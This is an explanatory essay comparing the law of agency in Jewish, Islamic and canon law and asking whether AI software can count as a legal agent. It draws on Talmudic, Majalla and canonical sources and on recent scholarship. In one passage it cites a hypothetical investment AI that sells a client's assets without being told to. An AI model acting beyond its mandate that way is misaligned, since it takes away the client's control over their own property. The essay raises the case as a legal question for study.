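# Agency in Jewish, Islamic and Canon Law, Applied to AI Agents

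## Acting through another person in Jewish, Islamic and canon law

Agency is the branch of law that governs what one person does in another's name. When a tenant pays rent to a manager the landlord has appointed, or a bridegroom stuck abroad sends a friend to speak his vows, somebody has to decide whose act it was. Jurists in Jewish law, Islamic law and the canon law of the Catholic Church have worked on this problem for centuries, for sacrifices and trials as well as trade. Their rules might now also apply to AI agents. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks for a user by taking actions, such as buying goods or sending messages, with little supervision.

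Suppose a man with a broken leg gives his neighbour ten dollars and asks her to buy a dozen eggs. Lawyers call the man the principal, the person for whom someone else acts. The neighbour is his agent. She has his authority, so her act counts as his. The grocer is a third party, as is anyone else outside the principal-agent relationship who deals with the agent or is harmed by the agent's actions. The man's instructions, including the ten-dollar limit, are the mandate, which gives the agent authority and sets its limits.

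If the neighbour brings back the eggs and the change, there is no dispute. But suppose eggs are scarce and she pays thirty-one dollars for the only carton. One question is whether the purchase binds the man, so that he owns the eggs and owes the grocer the price. Another is who bears the extra twenty-one dollars. The answer to the first doesn't necessarily settle the second. A court might hold the man to the sale, to protect a grocer who did nothing wrong, and still make the neighbour repay him. If she instead buys the eggs at the right price and drops them on the way home, the sale clearly binds him, and the only question is who bears the loss.

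Sub-delegation happens when an agent hands all or part of a task to another agent, as when the neighbour sends her son to the shop in her place. Ratification is a later approval that makes an unauthorised act binding. The man ratifies the purchase if he complains about the price but decides to keep the eggs.

Secular lawyers also distinguish kinds of authority. Actual authority is what the principal has indicated, in words or by conduct, that the agent may do. Implied authority is the unspoken part of actual authority and covers whatever the agent reasonably understands the task to need. Apparent authority arises when the principal's own words or conduct lead a third party to reasonably believe the agent has authority, even if the agent has none.

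Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, illustrate implied authority with a document that must be sent by overnight mail. The principal allows up to $100 and wants delivery by ten in the morning, but names no carrier. An agent who chooses a $95 courier over a $75 postal service because the post has been unreliable lately has probably acted within the mandate. An agent who spends $150 may owe the principal the extra $50. Jewish, Islamic and canon law divide the subject differently, but their jurists also had to deal with instructions that didn't cover everything the job turned out to require.

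### Jewish law

Halakha, Jewish religious law, draws its authority from a series of texts and the rabbis who interpret them, not from a legislature. The first of these texts is the Hebrew Bible, followed by the Mishnah, a collection of rabbinic rulings from about the year 200, and the Talmud, which preserves several centuries of debate about the Mishnah. Later scholars organized the law into codes. Moses Maimonides finished the *Mishneh Torah* around 1180, and Joseph Karo published the *Shulchan Arukh*, still the standard code, in 1565. Both codes have chapters on commercial agency. According to Maimonides, a person can appoint an agent to buy or sell by spoken agreement, without ceremony or witnesses.

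In Jewish law, an agent is a shaliach, literally someone sent, and agency is shelichut. Its founding maxim is that a person's agent is like himself. The Mishnah (Berakhot 5:5) uses the maxim to explain why a mistake by the person leading public prayer is a bad sign for the congregation that sent him. In the Talmud, at Kiddushin 41, the rabbis look for the legal basis of agency, asking what entitles anyone to appoint an agent.

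The rabbis derive agency from the Bible, case by case. A husband who divorces his wife "sends her" out of his house (Deuteronomy 24:1), and in the translation on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, the rabbis take the verb "send" to mean that he may deliver the bill of divorce through someone else. A farmer may use an agent to set aside teruma, the priests' share of the crop, because Numbers 18:28 has "you also" where "you" would have been enough. For sacrifices, Rabbi Yehoshua ben Korcha relied on Exodus 12:6, under which the whole assembly of Israel slaughters the Passover lamb. In practice one person slaughters for each group, so that person's act must count as the act of everyone in it.

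In the passage on Sefaria, the rabbis try to establish agency from fewer verses, but each example has a feature that might explain why agency works there and nowhere else. Divorce is secular compared with an offering, so agency in divorce does not prove that agency works for sacred things. Teruma takes effect by thought alone, so agency may be a leniency limited to acts as light as that. Priests already do most of the work of a sacrifice, so agency there may also be a special case.

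The rule for teruma can be derived only from divorce and sacrifices together. That leaves the words "you also" free for another use, and Rabbi Yannai derived from them a limit on who may serve as an agent. But Rabbi Yonatan drew a different lesson from the verse about the lamb, and on his reading agency in sacrifices needed some other basis.

The maxim therefore rests on a fairly cautious induction, though it sounds universal. The rabbis had people in mind throughout, so any application to software is an analogy. Their method suggests an objection the analogy would have to answer. Every agent in the known cases was human, and that may be the feature that made agency work.

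### Islamic law

Fiqh, or Islamic jurisprudence, starts from the Qur'an and from hadith, the reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did. Jurists extended both by consensus and analogy, and they formed schools. The main Sunni schools are the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali. The schools agree that agency is lawful but disagree about many of its details.

In Islamic law, agency is a contract called wakala, and the agent is called the wakil. Muslim jurists treated wakala as an ordinary commercial contract, alongside sale, hire and partnership, whereas the rabbis of the Talmud derived their general rule of agency from divorce, a crop offering and a sacrifice.

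Jurists often cite a story from the eighteenth chapter of the Qur'an in support of agency. A group of young believers wake in a cave after sleeping for centuries, and one of them proposes sending a companion to the town with their silver coin to find the purest food and bring some back (18:19). The coin belongs to the group, but one man will spend it and use his own judgment in choosing the food. However, the sleepers lived before Islam, and jurists dispute how far the practice of earlier peoples binds Muslims. This problem doesn't arise with hadith, which report that Muhammad himself used agents. In a much-cited report, he gave a man named Urwa al-Bariqi a dinar to buy a sheep, and what Urwa did with the dinar later became a leading case on agents who depart from their instructions.

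Between 1869 and 1876, a commission of Ottoman jurists codified much of Hanafi civil law in the Majalla, which includes a book on agency. Article 1449 defines agency as entrusting some business to another person and putting that person in one's own place for it. This is close to the Talmudic maxim, but the wording is narrower because the agent takes the principal's place for a particular piece of business.

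Wakala is also part of commercial law today. A depositor may appoint an Islamic bank to invest money for a fee, or a bank may appoint a customer to buy goods on its behalf. Many Islamic banks follow the standards of the Bahrain-based Accounting and Auditing Organization for Islamic Financial Institutions (AAOIFI). Its Shari'ah Standard No. 23 covers agency and the fuduli, a person who transacts for another without authority.

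### Canon law

Unlike halakha and fiqh, canon law, the law of the Catholic Church, has a living legislator, the pope. John Paul II promulgated both Codes now in force, the 1983 Code for the Latin Church and the 1990 Code for the Eastern Churches.

Canon law's maxims on agency appear among the eighty-eight "rules of law" that Pope Boniface VIII issued in 1298, short sayings that draw heavily on Roman law. In *The Rules of Canon Law by Vittorio Bartoccetti*, Peters translates rule 68 as "One can do through another what he can do himself." Under rule 72, someone who acts through another is treated as if he had acted in person, which is very nearly the Talmudic maxim in Latin.

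Such rules have less authority than their confident wording suggests. Bartoccetti, the twentieth-century canonist whose commentary Peters translates, quotes the old Roman warning that a rule only summarises existing law and that nobody should derive the law from it. Rule 68 alone therefore cannot settle whether a particular act can be delegated, and one has to consult the canons.

The canons contain two different institutions that are easily confused because both use the word "mandate". One is the delegation of governing power. Under canon 131 of the Vatican's *Code of Canon Law*, the power of governance is "ordinary" when the law itself attaches it to an office, and "delegated" when a person receives it other than through an office. A bishop can dispense people from certain Church laws because he is the bishop. A priest whom he authorises to grant one such dispensation is a delegate, and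 exercises public authority in granting it.

Catholic Answers' *Delegation* (2019), which reproduces an article by William Fanning on the older law, notes that "delegation" in ancient Roman law meant replacing one debtor with another. Fanning thinks the Church's practice most probably began with the Council of Sardica in 347, which provided for delegated judges in appeals to Rome. Popes regularly appointed delegates from the fifth century on.

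A procurator, by contrast, represents another person by mandate and governs nobody. Procurators typically act for a party in a Church trial or stand in for a bride or groom at a wedding. The 1917 Code, which Peters quotes, allowed marriage by proxy only on a special mandate to marry one particular person. The principal had to sign the mandate, along with a parish priest, another competent cleric or at least two witnesses. Canon 1105 of the 1983 Code keeps proxy marriage.

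Neither institution has much to do with everyday purchases. For contracts, canon 1290 in IntraText's *Code of Canon Law* gives the civil law of the territory the same effects in canon law, within the matters that the Church governs, except where civil law conflicts with divine law or canon law has its own rule. A close parallel in the Eastern Code, canon 1034 in IntraText's *CCEO*, refers to the civil law of the place where the parties make the contract. If a parish in Ohio orders chairs through its secretary and the secretary overspends, canon law largely follows Ohio law on who owes the price.

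Canon law is an awkward fit for commercial comparisons because its rules on delegates concern governing power, whereas shelichut and wakala cover purchases directly. Comparing a canonical delegate to an AI shopping agent therefore requires an analogy from governance to commerce as well as one from people to software.

### What AI agents do in late 2026

Riedl and Desai cite a real case in which a shopping bot bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. Rabbi Daniel Nevins gives other examples of what users have AI agents do, such as making appointments and buying plane tickets. His *Chukat 5785* (2025), a commentary on the weekly Torah reading, explicitly applies shelichut (agency) to such systems, so for Jewish law at least, the comparison comes from within the tradition. The Online Handbook for Jewish AI Ethics' *Halakhic Agency (Sheliḥut) and Artificial Intelligence* collects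 the Kiddushin passage and later rabbinic texts for the same purpose. Each tradition has its own requirements for legal agency, and calling software an "agent" does not satisfy them.

The usual measure of how much a user can hand over to an AI agent at once comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an AI agent should succeed half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. On METR's original plot, the length of task that the leading models could complete doubled every four months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time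 Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, the November update adds much longer tasks and shows that some abilities are still growing exponentially.

A time horizon of ten hours, for example, would mean that an AI agent succeeds half the time at tasks that take an expert ten hours, though the agent may finish far sooner. A user who hands over two jobs of that length should expect one of them to fail. The tasks used to measure time horizons are mostly software work, so the measure applies only loosely to tasks such as shopping or correspondence.

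Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. Advancing from three-minute tasks to thirty-minute ones was therefore much easier for AI systems than advancing from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Still, the tasks that AI agents can finish keep getting longer, and a long task can contain many small decisions that the user never sees.

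The evidence is weaker for those decisions. According to Newsroom America, METR also gave models tasks that call for judgment. Models designed new tests of AI ability, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task is much like buying groceries, so the results bear only indirectly on everyday errands, but implied authority depends on similar judgment. A program can check automatically whether the eggs arrived, but not whether the man with the broken leg would rather have paid thirty-one dollars or gone without.

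## Who can be an agent, and whether software qualifies

Suppose the man with the broken leg sends a nine-year-old boy for the eggs, and the boy settles a price with the grocer. A Hanafi jurist could treat the boy as the man's agent if the boy understands what buying and selling are. Most jurists of the other Islamic schools would refuse, and so would a rabbi. A Church court would not admit him as anyone's procurator before he turned eighteen. They disagree about what someone needs before his act can count as another person's.

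### Jewish law: understanding and the covenant

In Maimonides' code, any mentally competent Jewish adult may be an agent, including a married woman. Minors (boys under thirteen and girls under twelve), people who are insane, and people who can neither hear nor speak cannot be agents. The law takes them to lack da'at, the understanding of what one is doing that gives an act legal force. Because a child cannot make a binding sale for himself, he cannot make one for anyone else.

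In Sefaria's *Mishneh Torah, Sales 29:6*, Maimonides explains that minors and deaf-mutes cannot buy or sell under scriptural law, but that the sages let them trade so that they could support themselves. A deaf-mute could deal in movable goods by gesture, though not in land. The sages thus gave legal effect to acts by people whom they took to lack understanding, though this didn't make a child someone else's agent. Some modern rabbis argue that deaf people who can communicate, through schooling and sign language, shouldn't be classed among those who lack understanding.

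An agent must also be a member of the covenant, which in practice means a Jew. Rabbi Yannai drew this limit from the words "you also" in Numbers 18:28, reasoning that because the people who send agents belong to the covenant, their agents must too. The rule excludes non-Jews however competent or honest they are. According to some later authorities, a non-Jew cannot even be the agent of another non-Jew, because agency in this sense exists only among Jews.

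In his lectures on agency, the Israeli rabbi Michael Abraham discusses two explanations for why a non-Jew cannot be an agent for a Jew. The first is that Jews share a family-like national bond, which allows one Jew's deed to belong to another. The second is mutual responsibility, meaning that Jews answer for one another's observance. Abraham notes that if agency needs responsibility that runs both ways, a Jew apparently cannot be an agent for a non-Jew either. But he also raises a model in which a Jew has everything a non-Jew has plus a further layer of obligation. Under that model, a Jew could act for a non-Jew, although a non-Jew still could not act for a Jew.

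The rule is looser where money is concerned. Jewish law once recognised a class of non-Jewish slaves who took on most of the commandments. Such a slave could buy and sell as an agent, but he couldn't act as one in a marriage or divorce, because those laws did not apply to him. So an agent must be subject to the law that governs the act. Partnership may be another exception. A partner deals with property that is also his own, and Abraham considers whether the bond between partners might also be close enough for one partner's act to count as the other's. People can also agree to almost any terms in money matters. A creditor may tell a debtor to send the payment with anyone, and the creditor then bears the risk, even if the carrier is a child.

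Under a separate principle for employment, a worker's hand is like his employer's hand (Bava Metzia 10a). The Talmud uses this principle to help decide who owns what a labourer picks up during paid hours. Ephraim Navon, an early eighteenth-century rabbi in Constantinople, applied it to a non-Jewish labourer who builds the parapet that the Bible requires around a roof. The employer has bought the labour, so the work counts as his even though the labourer cannot be his agent. Not every authority would extend the principle this far. By analogy, though, this exception suits software better than the main rule does, since a user controls software more completely than any employer controls a worker. The analogy's weak point is that Navon's labourer was a person who had agreed to do the job.

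Without such an exception, software fails both requirements. Even a machine that undoubtedly had understanding would only be in the position of a capable non-Jewish adult, who cannot be a shaliach. In *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines*, Nevins (2019) asks whether an artificial agent could conceivably be treated as a person and, as a separate question, whether it could be treated as a Jew. The law committee of Conservative Judaism approved his responsum, a formal answer to questions of Jewish law, by eighteen votes to none.

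### Three readings of "like himself"

The maxim that a person's agent is like himself leaves open how far the likeness goes. Yosef Engel, a Galician rabbi of the late nineteenth century, distinguished three accounts in his book *Lekach Tov*:

- The agent remains a separate actor, and the law ascribes his deeds to the principal.
- The agent holds a power that comes from the principal, and acts by using it.
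- The agent is an extension of the principal's own person, like a longer arm.

Menachem Mendel Schneerson, the Lubavitcher Rebbe, later explained that each account applies somewhere in Jewish law, so there may be no need to choose a single account for all purposes.

The accounts give different results when something happens to the principal after the appointment. Suppose a husband sends an agent with a bill of divorce and loses his sanity before it arrives. If the agent is an extension of the husband, the divorce fails because the husband can no longer carry it out himself. If the husband has handed over a power, the agent may still be able to use it. In a lecture that contrasts authorisation with the "extended hand", Abraham discusses the case of a principal who dies.

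Neither Engel nor Schneerson was writing about software, but each account can be applied to it. Ascribing a deed means transferring it from one person to another, so the deed must first belong to someone. When the neighbour buys eggs for the man, the purchase would have been hers if she had not been acting for him. An AI agent that compares couriers and picks the $95 one looks like a separate actor from the outside, but without a principal its purchase would belong to nobody, so there is nothing to transfer.

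The idea of a transferred power, Engel's second account, runs into a different problem because it concerns legal power, the standing to change someone's rights by one's actions. Only someone who can have legal standing can hold that power. A user who gives an AI agent a saved card and a password has given it practical power, because the payment will go through, but a thief with the same card has that power too.

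Software seems to qualify most easily if an agent is an extension of the principal's body, since an arm has no understanding and keeps no commandments. But if an agent were only an arm, a child could serve as well as an adult, and Jewish law would have no reason to exclude children. A defender of this account could answer that a person becomes someone's arm only by agreeing to the task, which takes understanding, whereas a tool has no consent to give. That seems partly right, but it puts software in the same class as a pen, and a man who signs with a pen signs for himself and has no agent. The account also fits simple programs better than AI agents, because an AI agent can make choices that an arm can't, such as which courier to use.

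### Islamic law: the capacity to act and the capacity to owe

In Islamic law the principal must be able to do the act himself, and the agent must be sane and have discernment (tamyiz), the ability to tell benefit from harm. Article 943 of the Majalla gives a testable definition, under which a child has discernment if he knows that a sale transfers ownership from seller to buyer and can tell a gross overcharge, such as five parts in ten, from a slight one. Jurists usually expect discernment from about the age of seven.

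Hanafis require only discernment of an agent, so Article 1458 lets a discerning minor serve even if his guardian hasn't permitted him to trade. They cite a report that when Muhammad proposed to the widow Umm Salama, he had her young son conclude the marriage on her behalf. Hanafi law also protects a minor agent from liability. An adult who buys for someone else normally takes on the duties of the contract himself, including paying the price, and settles with the principal afterwards. When the agent is a minor, those duties go straight to the principal.

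Shafi'i jurists start from the rule that nobody can do for another what he cannot do for himself. A minor cannot make a binding sale of his own, so he cannot make one as an agent. Most Maliki and Hanbali jurists also exclude minors, though some accept a discerning child who has his guardian's permission. The dispute is partly about whether the age limit exists to stop children from losing their own property, in which case it matters little when the property is someone else's, or to define whose words can make a contract at all, in which case it still applies.

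These rules rest on a general theory of legal capacity, ahliyya. *Determining Legal Status and Liability of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence System* (Saparwadi, Priyono and Setyowati, 2026) divides this capacity into its two traditional parts. The first is the capacity to have rights and duties, which comes with being human. A fetus has it in part, so it can inherit but owes nothing. Once born, a child can own property and owe money, with a guardian acting in its place. The second is the capacity to perform legal acts, which depends on reason and develops later. An infant has none of it, a discerning child has some, and a sane adult has all of it.

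Debts and claims also need a bearer, which jurists call the dhimma, a word that also means "covenant". It is like an account that each human being has, in which the law records what he owes and what others owe him. *Concluding Contracts Using Robots and Smart Agents* (Al-Rifai, 2025) quotes a classical definition that identifies the capacity for rights and duties with the "trust" of Qur'an 33:72, which the heavens, the earth and the mountains refused and human beings accepted. If capacity comes from this trust, a machine lacks it just as the mountains do, however intelligent the machine is.

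### Canon law: orders, age and reputation

Canon 129 names people in holy orders as those qualified for the governing power that a delegate exercises, because the Church regards this power as existing by divine institution and connects it with ordination. Lay people may "cooperate" in its exercise, but canonists disagree about how much that covers. Canon law explicitly allows lay people to sit with clerics as judges where the bishops' conference permits it. Where priests and deacons are lacking, it also allows a bishop who has the Holy See's permission to delegate a suitable lay person to officiate at weddings.

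A procurator in a trial must be an adult of good reputation (canon 1483), presumably because the court and the other side have to rely on what the procurator files. The 1917 Code ordinarily required procurators to be Catholic as well. The current Code has dropped that condition for procurators but keeps it for advocates, who argue the case, unless the bishop makes an exception. Canon 1105 sets no age or religion for a marriage proxy, but it requires the principal to choose the proxy and the proxy to carry out the task in person.

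Canon law also gives children capacity in stages. It presumes that they have the use of reason from the age of seven, and from fourteen they may bring certain spiritual cases themselves, but they cannot act as procurator for anyone else until eighteen. Canon law can therefore require more of an agent than of a principal, whereas Hanafi law allows a child to bind an adult to a purchase that would not bind the child.

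The canons don't mention software. By analogy, an AI agent could not be a delegate, because it is neither ordained nor baptized. A procurator need not be either, but he must be someone whose age and character a court can check, and whom it can suspend and fine for taking a bribe (canon 1489).

### The argument against software, premise by premise

Jewish, Islamic and canon law support arguments of the same form. An agent must have a certain capacity, software lacks it, and therefore software cannot be an agent. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the premises.

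Saparwadi and colleagues concede that an AI system has no reason (*'aql*) in the religious sense and so fails the classical condition that an agent have capacity. But they think the condition exists to ensure that an agent can understand its duties and carry them out as intended. Because AI systems often carry out tasks better than people do, they conclude that an AI system can validly serve in a restricted agency (*wakala muqayyada*), where the principal sets the limits in advance and the program code contains them. Interpreting a rule by its purpose is a respectable method, but their argument shows only that AI systems can carry out duties, not that they can understand them. The method also works poorly for rules that depend on status. In Jewish law, a boy of eleven cannot be an agent even if he understands a purchase better than his father does.

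Companies are a better counterexample. Islamic banks have no minds, yet they serve as agents every day. *A Shariah Analysis on Artificial Intelligence and Its Adoption* (Zulkepli, Muneem and colleagues, 2026) quotes a policy of Malaysia's central bank on one kind of Islamic financing, under which a party to the contracts may be a natural person or a legal entity with capacity. Modern jurists reached this position by analogy with charitable endowments and the public treasury, which had long held property separately from any individual. It seems, then, that an entity need not be human to owe debts. The usual reply is that a bank has officers who understand on its behalf and assets to pay with. A legislature could assign assets to software, but that would not supply the understanding. Saparwadi and colleagues also worry that people would use a machine's legal personality to escape their own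 responsibilities.

The child agent in Hanafi law also shows that an agent doesn't have to bear the debts. Similarly, when a master authorised a slave to trade, the slave's transactions were valid and, as Saparwadi and colleagues describe the rule, the master was liable for the debts. These cases narrow the premise, because an agent can evidently do without full liability of his own, but they don't remove it, because both the child and the slave had reason.

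The same point weakens the comparison Saparwadi and colleagues rely on most, between an AI system and the authorised slave. They say that the master paid because the slave lacked freedom, and that the slave could make valid contracts because he had reason. An AI system also depends on an owner, which might help show who should pay for its mistakes but doesn't explain why its contracts should be valid. Saparwadi and colleagues are also inconsistent about how strong the comparison is. They class it in one passage as an analogy between equals, and later as an "inferior" analogy, in which the ruling holds less firmly for the new case than for the old one.

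The claim that software lacks the capacity can also be challenged, at least if the capacity is discernment as the Majalla defines it. A current AI model can explain that a sale transfers ownership, and it can tell a gross overcharge from a slight one when asked. It is less clear whether it acts on that knowledge when it shops, as the bot that spent $31.43 on a dozen eggs suggests. Saparwadi and colleagues propose the term "functional tamyiz", or functional discernment, for the ability of such systems to check whether a contract's conditions are met and reject terms that break them. The researchers don't call this reason, because they think reason also requires moral judgment and an awareness of consequences. They cite the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room", a thought experiment in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding any of them.

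Nevins draws on a similar halfway category from a scale by the machine ethics writers Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen. The middle of the scale is "functional morality", which covers systems that can assess some of the morally significant aspects of their own actions. Above it is full moral agency, which Nevins thought impossible for machines in 2019 and perhaps undesirable. He adds that AI might be smart without ever becoming conscious.

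A judge cannot directly observe whether a machine understands, but the same is true of a child. Under the Majalla, the test is what the child can tell apart, and the rabbis who reconsidered the status of deaf people did so because of what those people could evidently say and do. If outward conduct is good enough evidence for a child, there must be a reason to refuse it from a machine. One reason is that a child is the same kind of creature as the judge, who knows from his own case what usually lies behind correct answers. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing could give the same answers for other reasons, so its answers are weaker evidence, though they are still some evidence.

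Zulkepli and colleagues reject the comparison with a child altogether. They argue that a minor is a human subject who can grow into full legal capacity, while AI has no legal personality or intention of its own and is not developing toward full responsibility. But in Islamic law, human beings who never acquire reason still have a dhimma, so having one can't depend on the potential to mature. The argument against the comparison therefore seems to rest only on the child being human.

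Much of the disagreement is over whether the capacity software lacks is a skill or a status, such as being human or belonging to a covenant. Improvements in the models weaken the argument against software only if the capacity is a skill. Zulkepli and colleagues describe today's AI as limited to narrow, specialised tools, which is out of date, but correcting this would not change their conclusion, which depends on status. Saparwadi and colleagues call their ruling provisional and would revise it if an AI system were ever shown to have consciousness equivalent to human reason.

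### What Muslim authors conclude about the contracts

Most of the Muslim authors accept that software has no legal capacity of its own, but they disagree about what happens to the contracts it makes.

*The Legal Enforceability of Contracts made by Electronic Agents under Islamic Law* (Almajid 2010), a doctoral dissertation on Saudi Arabia, concludes that contracts negotiated by software are unenforceable under Islamic law as it stands, for three reasons. First, a contract needs mutual consent, but when software negotiates, the users themselves never exchange an offer and an acceptance. Second, the software can't consent on the users' behalf, because it doesn't meet the conditions for being an agent. Third, software can't be a party in its own right, because the dhimma is an ethical concept made for human beings. Almajid thought this result was bad for Saudi commerce and urged jurists to interpret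 the old concepts less narrowly, with the public interest in view.

Later authors mostly avoid that result by treating the user as the contracting party. Zulkepli and colleagues consider AI a tool and argue that the law should attribute its actions to the person who designs, owns or uses it. But they find the existing standards inadequate. AAOIFI's standard on agency requires an agent to have legal capacity and gives no guidance on systems that trade by themselves. In Zulkepli and colleagues' example, investment software predicts a downturn and sells a client's assets without being told to, which may exceed the client's mandate. Calling the software a tool establishes that it isn't the seller, but leaves open whether the client agreed to the sale.

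Saparwadi and colleagues offer a partial answer to the problem of consent. Most schools count the parties among the essential elements, or pillars, of a contract, and an AI system does not qualify as a party. The Hanafis recognise only one pillar, the offer and acceptance, and treat everything else as presupposed by it. On the Hanafi view, code that runs later can express an agreement that people have already made. This works well for automatic insurance against flight delays, where the parties agree in advance that a two-hour delay triggers payment. It works less well for an AI agent that negotiates a price, because the terms it settles on did not exist when its user consented.

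Some of the disagreement is only about labels. *Artificial Intelligence as a Digital Wakil* (Harman, Zainal and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI can act as a wakil in Islamic finance, for instance by screening out forbidden investments for a customer. But it also describes AI as a smart tool, accepts that it lacks legal capacity, and allows it the title "digital wakil" only if humans supervise it, its algorithms are transparent, and the institution that deploys it takes full responsibility. The paper also reports the view of Miszairi Sitiris and Saheed Busari that AI cannot enter an agency contract by itself because it lacks reason and a dhimma. The two positions are compatible, because if a customer appoints an investment firm and the firm uses software to pick the shares, the firm is the agent in law and the software does part of its work.

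Al-Rifai holds that a marriage concluded by means of a robot is valid because it has all the pillars and meets all the conditions of a contract. The other two traditions are strict about who can act in a marriage. A marriage proxy in canon law has to act in person, and the slave who could trade for a Jewish principal could not act in a wedding. But Al-Rifai's ruling need not mean that the robot has any capacity. Al-Rifai requires the parties to any contract to have capacity, authority over the matter, and free consent. The couple and the bride's guardian can meet these conditions themselves, while the robot only conveys their words.

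The closest thing to an official position is the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025), adopted in Doha. The academy is a body of jurists within the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, and its resolutions are influential but do not bind national courts. The resolution declares the development and use of AI permissible by default, subject to six conditions that include a lawful purpose, the protection of private rights, and honesty and transparency in use. It does not rule on whether an AI system can be a wakil. The academy only recommended a study of legal personality, the last of Almajid's three obstacles.

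## Helpers that are not agents: messengers, animals and instruments

A nine-year-old boy cannot be an agent in Jewish law, but he can fetch the eggs. Suppose the man with the broken leg writes a note, "One dozen eggs at nine dollars, please", and the boy carries it to the grocer with the money. If the grocer hands over the eggs, he has sold them to the man. The boy decides nothing, so he doesn't need to understand what a sale is. He is an instrument, meaning a person, animal or thing that carries out part of an act without being an agent in law. The person who uses an instrument is the sender, and the act is the sender's own.

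Software that fails every test of capacity might therefore still do legally useful work if its part in the act is small enough. The rabbis of the Talmud discussed how small that part has to be, using an elephant as an example.

### Food carried by an elephant

On the Sabbath, Jewish law lets a person walk only two thousand cubits, roughly a kilometre, beyond the place where he is staying. He can shift this boundary by having food, called an eruv, set down at a chosen spot before the Sabbath begins. The eruv makes that spot his legal residence for the day, and he measures the distance from there. According to My Jewish Learning's *Eruvin 31*, he can delegate setting down the food only to a competent agent, because the act has this legal effect.

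Hadran, an organisation that promotes Talmud study among women, publishes the passage in Hebrew and English in *Eruvin 31*. Under the Mishnah, the eruv fails if the sender gives the food to a deaf-mute, an "imbecile" (the translation's word) or a minor to put in place. It also fails if the carrier rejects the idea of an eruv, as a Samaritan does. But the eruv is valid if the sender has told a competent person to receive the food from the carrier and set it down.

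An early teaching that the rabbis quote applies the same rule to animals. If an elephant or a monkey carries the food to the right spot, there is no eruv unless the sender has told a person to take the food from the animal.

The rabbis saw two ways this could go wrong. The first was that the animal might never arrive. Rav Hisda answered that the rule covers only a sender who stands and watches until the animal reaches the receiver. The second was that the receiver might not take the food, which the sender can't see clearly from that distance. Rav Yehiel answered that the law presumes that an agent completes his task, so the sender may trust the receiver, a human agent, to take the food without seeing him do it.

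An eruv for the Sabbath boundary needs a competent adult, but a minor may collect food from the neighbours for an eruv that joins the homes around a courtyard. The rabbis explained that the courtyard eruv only connects existing domains, whereas the Sabbath boundary requires a new residence. The competence they demanded therefore depended partly on how much the act would change.

### What the presumption rests on

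Rav Nahman accepted the presumption only for rabbinic laws. For biblical laws, he thought somebody had to see the agent do the job. Rav Sheshet relied on the presumption for both and, according to Hadran's *Eruvin 32*, offered three proofs.

One proof concerns the new grain, which biblical law forbids anyone to eat until the priests have made an offering from it in the Temple. People far from Jerusalem couldn't know when this had happened, but they could eat the grain from midday. Rav Sheshet inferred that they were trusting the priests as their agents. Rav Nahman replied that they were trusting the court, which would not be lazy about such a duty. Another concerns a woman who owed offerings after childbirth. She put money in a Temple collection box and could eat sacred food that night, without having seen anyone make the offerings. Rav Nahman replied that a court of priests never left until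 it had spent all the money in the box.

In the last proof, a man known for his strictness over tithes invites someone to pick figs from his tree, and the rabbis presume that he has tithed the figs. Rav Nahman attributed this presumption to the man's strictness, not to any rule about agents. In all three cases, he traced the trust to a particular body or person with a reputation for reliability.

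Whether the presumption could extend to an AI agent depends on what the presumption is based on. Rabbenu Hananel, an eleventh-century commentator whose note appears on AlHaTorah, connects it to consent: the sender asked the receiver to take the food, and the receiver agreed. An AI agent doesn't agree to a task in that sense, even if it replies that it will do it. If the presumption instead reflects how rarely agents fail, it might extend to a reliable enough AI agent. The elephant case counts somewhat against this reading, because the rabbis required the sender to watch the animal and never asked how well trained it was. The closest equivalent for an AI agent is probably to check a record of what it did, preferably one from the mail system or the bank rather than from the AI agent itself.

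### The "act of a monkey"

Later rabbis called a purely mechanical step *ma'aseh kof*, the act of a monkey. The idea became useful in divorce. A bill of divorce takes effect when the husband or his agent delivers it to the wife or her agent, and a non-Jew cannot be an agent for this purpose. This was a serious problem for a husband whose wife lived far away if only non-Jews were travelling there.

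Nevins cites the solution recorded by Asher ben Yehiel, a leading authority of around 1300. The husband wrote a letter appointing a Jew in his wife's town as his agent, and gave the bill of divorce to a non-Jewish traveller. The traveller handed it to the agent, who delivered it to the wife. Asher saw no reason to invalidate such a divorce, since the traveller had done no more than a monkey could. He reported that Jews in Germany and France followed this practice on the authority of the twelfth-century scholar Rabbenu Tam, and that they sent betrothals the same way.

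In the fourteenth century, Yerucham ben Meshullam reported an earlier scholar's objection that a non-Jew is outside the Jewish law of divorce. Yerucham's teachers found this puzzling. The objection would be decisive if the husband had appointed the non-Jew to act in his place, but the husband had only used him to carry something.

Karo included the rule in his code. In a gloss printed in Sefaria's *דין השליחות והחזרה ממנו. ובו סט סעיפים*, the code's chapter on agents in divorce, Moses Isserles noted that some authorities disagreed and that he had never seen the practice followed. Those authorities held that a husband could not appoint a delivery agent in writing, but they did not object to the person who carried the letter. Newer technology has raised the same issue. According to Ziring's *The Videoteleconference Get*, the husband must directly instruct whoever writes and delivers the document,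 and for the last 150 years rabbis have been examining what counts as direct instruction.

Another rule in the same chapter requires an agent delivering a divorce document to be competent at the beginning and end of his task, but not throughout. If he loses his sanity on the road and recovers before he delivers the document, the divorce is valid. If a child sets out with the document and comes of age on the way, the divorce is invalid because he was not competent when he set out.

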